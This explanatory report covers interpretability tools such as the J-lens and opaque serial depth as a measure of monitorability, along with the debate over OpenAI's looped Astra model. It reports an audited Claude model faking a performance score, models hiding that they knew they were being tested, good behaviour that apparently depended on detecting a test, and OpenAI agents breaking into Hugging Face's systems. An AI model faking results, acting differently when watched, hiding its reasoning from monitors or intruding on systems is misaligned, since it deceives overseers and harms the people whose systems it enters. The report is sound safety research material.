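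Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. The researchers use "J-space" for the activations that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To see whether that part mattered, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped in a different item before it answered:

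| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens directions | 88% |
| The part of each concept's activation inside the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of each concept's activation | 5% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance, and the researchers scaled every change to the same size. So a small share of the activation largely determined which item the model named.

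Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that when researchers removed the J-space contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The 10% figure therefore understates how much the lens can help someone follow a model's reasoning.

The lens can also miss things that affect the output. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the language but continued the passage in Spanish. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the J-space in the same way. The lens also works poorly in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. In October 2026 Anthropic released an improved version, the J++ lens.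 *Circuits Updates – October 2026* explains that some token positions had added noise to the average, and that the new version learns to discard most of this noise.

### What the tools found in Claude

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a motive and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behavior may therefore have depended partly on recognizing the test, which the researchers could not have learned from its answers alone.

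In another example, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation".

Auditors of the same model also used natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. This method also revealed cases where Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was in a test but didn't mention it.

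These cases show that the tools can find something important in a model that people use, but not how often they miss a problem or raise a false alarm. A lab would need to know that before relying on the tools.

### Is the explanation tied to the computation?

Guide Labs objects that standard training never ties an explanation to the model's computation. This objection applies most clearly to natural language autoencoders. They are trained to reconstruct activations, not to write true sentences, so an explanation could include plausible details that the model never represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

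The objection is weaker against the J-lens. The swaps changed the model's answers as the readings predicted, so in those cases the readings corresponded to something the model used. But an analyst has to run such a test for each new claim, whereas in Steerling the named concepts contribute to every prediction by design.

These methods have a practical advantage over Guide Labs' approach because they work on the models people use. Steerling scored well below the average of similar-sized models, and its explanations cover only the last step of a prediction. The J-lens reads intermediate steps in Claude without affecting its performance. A lab that wants to monitor its best model this year has little reason to wait for a new architecture, even if a purpose-built model would give more reliable explanations.

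### How far the tools depend on architecture

Tools that only read the residual stream depend least on the architecture. An autoencoder needs vectors from the stream, and the J-lens also needs derivatives. Analysts have to refit both for each new model but may not need to redesign them. Anthropic demonstrates the J++ lens on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, so the method isn't limited to Claude.

Tools that trace computation need a rule for every nonlinear operation. Arora and colleagues use these for Llama:

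| Operation | What they hold fixed | What this leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | The divisor | Why the vector has that length |
| Swish | The sigmoid | Why the gate is that far open |
| Attention | The attention weights | Why the head chose those tokens |

Gated layers need a further rule because they multiply two projections. Suppose the projections give 3 and 2, so the product is 6. If a method assigns credit by multiplying each number by its gradient, each gets 6, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues halve the gradients, so each gets 3 and the total matches the product.

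Gated layers also made older tools for looking at neurons inadequate. In an ungated layer, analysts could mostly look for text that gave a neuron a large positive activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, built a new tool because both projections in a gated neuron can be positive or negative. In SwiGLU, the four combinations work like this:

| Gate projection | Other projection | Neuron's output |
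|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

The output is positive in both the first and last rows, though each projection has the opposite sign in one row from the other. Gerstner and Schütze found that the sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions, so an analyst who looked only at the output could confuse them.

Mixture-of-experts models choose which experts process each token. An analyst can hold that choice fixed, as with attention weights, but the graph then won't show why the model chose those experts. A transcoder for such a layer also has to reproduce the outputs of different weights for different tokens.

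Linear attention is less of an obstacle than it seems. MiniMax's version stores a running matrix instead of separate tokens, but expanding its update rule gives

output = Σᵢ γᵗ⁻ⁱ(kᵢ · qₜ)vᵢ

Each earlier token i still has its own weight, which an analyst can hold fixed. Newer designs that partly overwrite the matrix need more complicated rules. In a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, one neuron can have a different role on each pass, so the graph needs a separate copy of the neuron for each pass. Barez and colleagues list extending these methods beyond transformers as one of the field's open problems.

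### What interpretability teams now aim for

Two leading teams have given up complete understanding as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as an influence on this change.

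Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on decomposing models into understandable parts. It now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation.

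This shift probably reduces labs' demand for analyzable layers. A bilinear layer is most useful to researchers who want to know exactly how features combine, but a team that wants to know whether a model has recognized that it is being tested can use the J-lens on whatever architecture the lab has chosen.

No interpretability team at a leading lab appears to have reported that its work changed the architecture of a released model. Lindsey describes the team's current work as monitoring, finding the causes of unwanted behavior, and basic research on how models reason and generalize, but does not mention influencing the next model's architecture.

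The J-lens led Anthropic to a new training method. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behavior directly. After this training, words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

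## Readable reasoning and recurrent depth

Analysts can adapt the tools for reading internal states to almost any architecture. Written reasoning is easier to lose, because models write out their reasoning partly to get around a limit of the transformer, and a lab that removes the limit may lose the text too. If a lab has ever given up performance to keep its models easy to analyze, the evidence is most likely to be in decisions that affect written reasoning.

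### Why a transformer has to write out long reasoning

Suppose a puzzle takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model with 60 layers can do one step per layer. The model reaches its top layer after 60 steps, and to continue it has to write the result down and read it back in. Attention can't carry the result back to the bottom layer, because each layer can read only what the model had computed for earlier tokens up to that layer. The model therefore has to write down an intermediate result at least three times.

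Making the model wider may not help. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites results from complexity theory showing that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step cannot be solved by any circuit of practical size with few layers. One is a standard form of planning.

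Nobody chose the transformer for its readable reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected capable agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors, so that people could judge them only by their behavior. Korbak explains the better outcome by saying "we got lucky". Part of the luck was architectural, since transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. The rest was that models were bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to. That weakness could disappear as models improve, whatever their architecture.

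Korbak and colleagues appealed for readable reasoning in July 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum gave similar advice in January 2026, both before any leading lab was known to have changed this part of the design. The Forum also wanted developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing, and to report the results when they release a model. But both appeals are hard to apply to a design in which the model still writes out its reasoning but does more computation between tokens. To apply them, developers need a way to measure the computation that isn't written out.

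### Counting the unwritten steps

In March 2026 Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed such a measure, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between two points that people can read. To calculate it, they break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and count operations that can run in parallel as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the additions can happen in pairs, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

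Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add in two rounds, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add in two rounds | 3 |
| **Whole network** | | **9** |

Now suppose the network runs its second hidden layer three times before producing an output. The depth becomes 2 + 3 × 4 + 3 = 17, although the network has no new weights. If it instead ran from start to finish three times and wrote a readable result after each run, the depth would still be 9.

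Formally, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant lookup table could make any function look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion, so the bound grew only 2.6 times while the parameter count grew 27 times.

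Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November paper from Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, S is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. They define the simple operations a little differently, so their figures aren't comparable with Google's. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82:

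| How the model reasons | Depth |
|---|---|
| One pass per token | 4,920 |
| One pass per token, with 1,000 tokens of written reasoning | 4,920 |
| All 60 layers run three times per token | 14,760 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as vectors instead of words | 4,920,000 |

Doubling the width would add only about 5% to the first figure, and doubling the length of the text about 1%. The last row describes a design like COCONUT, an experimental model from Meta that feeds its final vector directly into its first layer. Looping is a much smaller change, but the number of loops can vary, and enough of them would make it as large.

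### DiffusionGemma and what counts as readable

The count depends heavily on which points people can read. Google's DiffusionGemma, released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token at a time. Between steps it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and a vector for each position, which they can't read directly.

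*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's depth at 608,016 if people can't read what passes between steps, which is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

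To find out which figure was fairer, they reduced the information in the vectors to a few likely tokens per position. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, didn't lower the model's scores on math, science and coding tests. With the 3% threshold, most of the tokens kept were guesses at the final text. In separate tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

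This is good evidence that an architecture that seems opaque from its description can be fairly readable in practice. But Engels and colleagues work at the company that built the model, and they warn that the result depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma makes each vector by averaging the vectors of actual tokens, which keeps it close to words. A different design, or heavy training on whether answers are correct, could make the vectors much harder to read. The process by which the model reaches an answer is also harder to follow, because the model can revise any word in the block at every step, and later words can influence earlier ones.

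Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as having high depth because their rule depends on how developers built and trained a model, not on whether analysts have managed to read it. A point counts as readable only if the model learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code, and the developer hasn't since added new symbols or made the model treat the output as some other kind of data. They doubt that analyzing internal vectors can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect such analysis to become less effective as models grow.

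Their rule is practical because a lab can apply it before training a model, but it ignores what happens to the text afterwards. If a model's written reasoning becomes gibberish during training, its depth by this measure doesn't change.

### Slow growth in open-weight models

Sheffield and colleagues applied their measure to open-weight models and found that depth closely followed the number of layers and had grown slowly in recent years. No open-weight model that reasons in writing had a depth above 17,000, and the researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers had made models think longer by letting them write more, so most of the extra computation passed through text.

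Two recent models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Kimi K3's high depth comes from its linear attention, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to a flaw in their definition of depth, which gives full weight to long sequences of operations that take very little compute.

This slow growth doesn't show that labs deliberately limited depth. Extra layers are expensive and written reasoning improved results, so labs had commercial reasons to build models this way. Testing whether they would give up performance or savings would require a deeper design that worked better or cost less.

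### The case for recurrent depth

Recurrent depth may be such a design. A looped transformer, as a model with recurrent depth is also called, runs some of its layers several times on the same token before writing the next one. If a 32-layer model runs all its layers twice, it does about as much arithmetic as a 64-layer model but has half as many weights to store and fetch from memory. This way, a lab can get better performance from a model of a given size.

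How much more is unclear. In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, Kahn (2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Those figures must depend on the comparison, because running a layer again takes as much arithmetic as running a new one. According to an AI-written literature summary in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), researchers had long found that extra parameters helped more than extra loops at matched compute. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, reportedly overcame this with just two loops.

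Kahn mentions another commercial attraction, which is that when a better model writes out less of its reasoning, rivals have less text to train a cheaper model on.

The number of loops in published models hasn't risen steadily. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025, trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 after training. Later, larger models have used between two and four. If adding loops stops improving results at scale, competition won't push labs to use many of them. Nobody has published a test of this at the size of a frontier model.

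A looped model would be much more opaque if all its passes shared one store of keys and values. In an ordinary looped model, each pass has its own. With a shared store, the first pass on a new token could read what the last pass had computed for an earlier token. Unwritten reasoning could then continue from token to token, and its depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

### What is known about Astra

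On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Its source was one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI would be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

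Pachocki replied for OpenAI within hours, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-authored the July 2025 appeal.

News outlets have not kept the report and its confirmation apart. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts*, from September 2, presents Astra's use of recurrent depth as a fact, and so does Kahn. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI disputes that it used the technique or only that the technique made Astra harder to read. The evidence stands like this:

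| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information, from an unnamed person | Reported; Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied it |
| OpenAI limited its use to keep the reasoning readable | The Information | Reported |
| Astra's depth is less than twice GPT-4's | Pachocki | OpenAI's statement; outsiders can't check it |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | OpenAI's system card | Confirmed, with test results |
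| Architecture is not the reason | OpenAI's system card and staff | OpenAI's judgment |

Kahn and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, in *Astra is hard to monitor*) both paraphrase OpenAI researchers as acknowledging limited use of looping. But Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher at the time, wrote that the day a leading lab trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", and that it had not come. Korbak may have meant only models that reason at length without writing, which would not rule out a few loops. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the claim about looping to "some reporting".

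### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told its models to follow certain rules as they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. In 2025 Korbak had counted models' poor control over their reasoning as luck, and that weakness was disappearing. The architectural part of the luck seemed to remain, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning that a task required it to write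 out.

But Astra needs less written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how long a task Astra can complete without any, measured by the time a person would take. That length may have risen about tenfold, although some test problems may have been in Astra's training data. Mowshowitz puts the new figure at 30 minutes, and would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability.

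OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is "quite confident" that the greater control is "not differentially due to any architectural changes", and Korbak attributed the wider loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could have contributed significantly. They point out that Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had two thirds the depth of GPT-4 and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, depth tripled between the two releases.

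A rough calculation shows that depth could matter this much. The forum post on Astra's architecture cites experiments on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase the length about sixfold. This is weak evidence, because the post's author has little confidence in the 1.3 figure and expects loops to help less than new layers. Still, a difference "within a factor of two" could be important.

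OpenAI could settle the question by training two smaller models that differ only in their loops and comparing how well monitors can follow each model's reasoning. It doesn't appear to have published such an ablation.

### Replies to the alarm

Some researchers think the reaction was out of proportion. Raschka argues that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, without suppressing written reasoning, and that a lab would get the same effect from a bigger model. The forum post similarly argues that a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model. On this view, the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on its depth, and Astra's depth is modest.

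Greenblatt answered that OpenAI might be able to change the depth easily. Adding layers to a finished model takes a good deal of further training, but a looped model may work with more loops after little or no further training. Pachocki's statement would be true of a model that OpenAI had set to run few loops and could later set to run more. Greenblatt asked whether such a setting exists, whether using it would improve performance, and whether the design makes greater depth the natural next step, and said the news would be much less concerning if the answers were no.

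Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took a position between the two. Nanda wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers but thought the risk of a slide toward many loops was "super bad". Several others were more worried about the precedent than about the model itself. According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, didn't know whether recurrence made Astra much harder to monitor but warned that OpenAI could now greatly increase it.

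A more basic disagreement is about whether written reasoning is worth protecting at all. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and objected to making its readability a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful method shouldn't be broken early just because it will eventually fail, when nothing can replace it. Shavit's argument is stronger for now. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Greenblatt, who helped investigate, wrote that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

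### Did OpenAI give up performance?

If The Information's account is fully accurate, the Astra case contains both kinds of evidence. OpenAI adopted a technique that improves performance and can make reasoning harder to read, but limited it to keep the reasoning readable. That limit would be the closest thing on record to a leading lab accepting a worse model so that people could analyze it.

Even then, nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the limit hurt the model's performance, if at all. Loopie's developers settled on two loops without that motive, so a few loops may be the most efficient choice. The limit was a sacrifice only if OpenAI knew that more loops gave a better model and turned them down. OpenAI does monitor all of Astra's tool use, which it says takes significant compute, but monitoring doesn't require a less capable model.

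OpenAI promises in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations, but the card doesn't give the limit. Korbak and Jasmine Wang, another safety researcher, called for leading labs to jointly rule out unreadable reasoning, and Pachocki has argued for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors or governments would enforce. No leading lab appears to have committed to a maximum depth.

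### Proposals for disclosure

Most of the argument about Astra concerned facts that OpenAI could have published. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly report how much their architectures allow reasoning, or communication between copies of a model, that never appears in the text, and that someone outside the company verify the reports. Sheffield and colleagues suggest stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's. A lab could then say that its new model was 1.5 times as deep as a particular open-weight one without revealing how it worked. Pachocki's comparison had this form, but GPT-4 was a poor baseline because OpenAI has never published its architecture.

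A lab that wanted to go beyond disclosure could promise a result, such as keeping its models monitorable to some standard, or promise not to build certain architectures. OpenAI's pledge is about results. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion from before the Astra report, one contributor prefers a ban on architectures while labs are competing so hard. Neuralese is reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Depth suits a ban because a lab can calculate it before training, whereas it can test monitorability only once the model exists, when the lab has a strong reason to release it.

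A limit on depth would still miss some of what happened with Astra, because control over written reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which doesn't change depth. Any rule based on architecture would therefore also need tests of the finished model.
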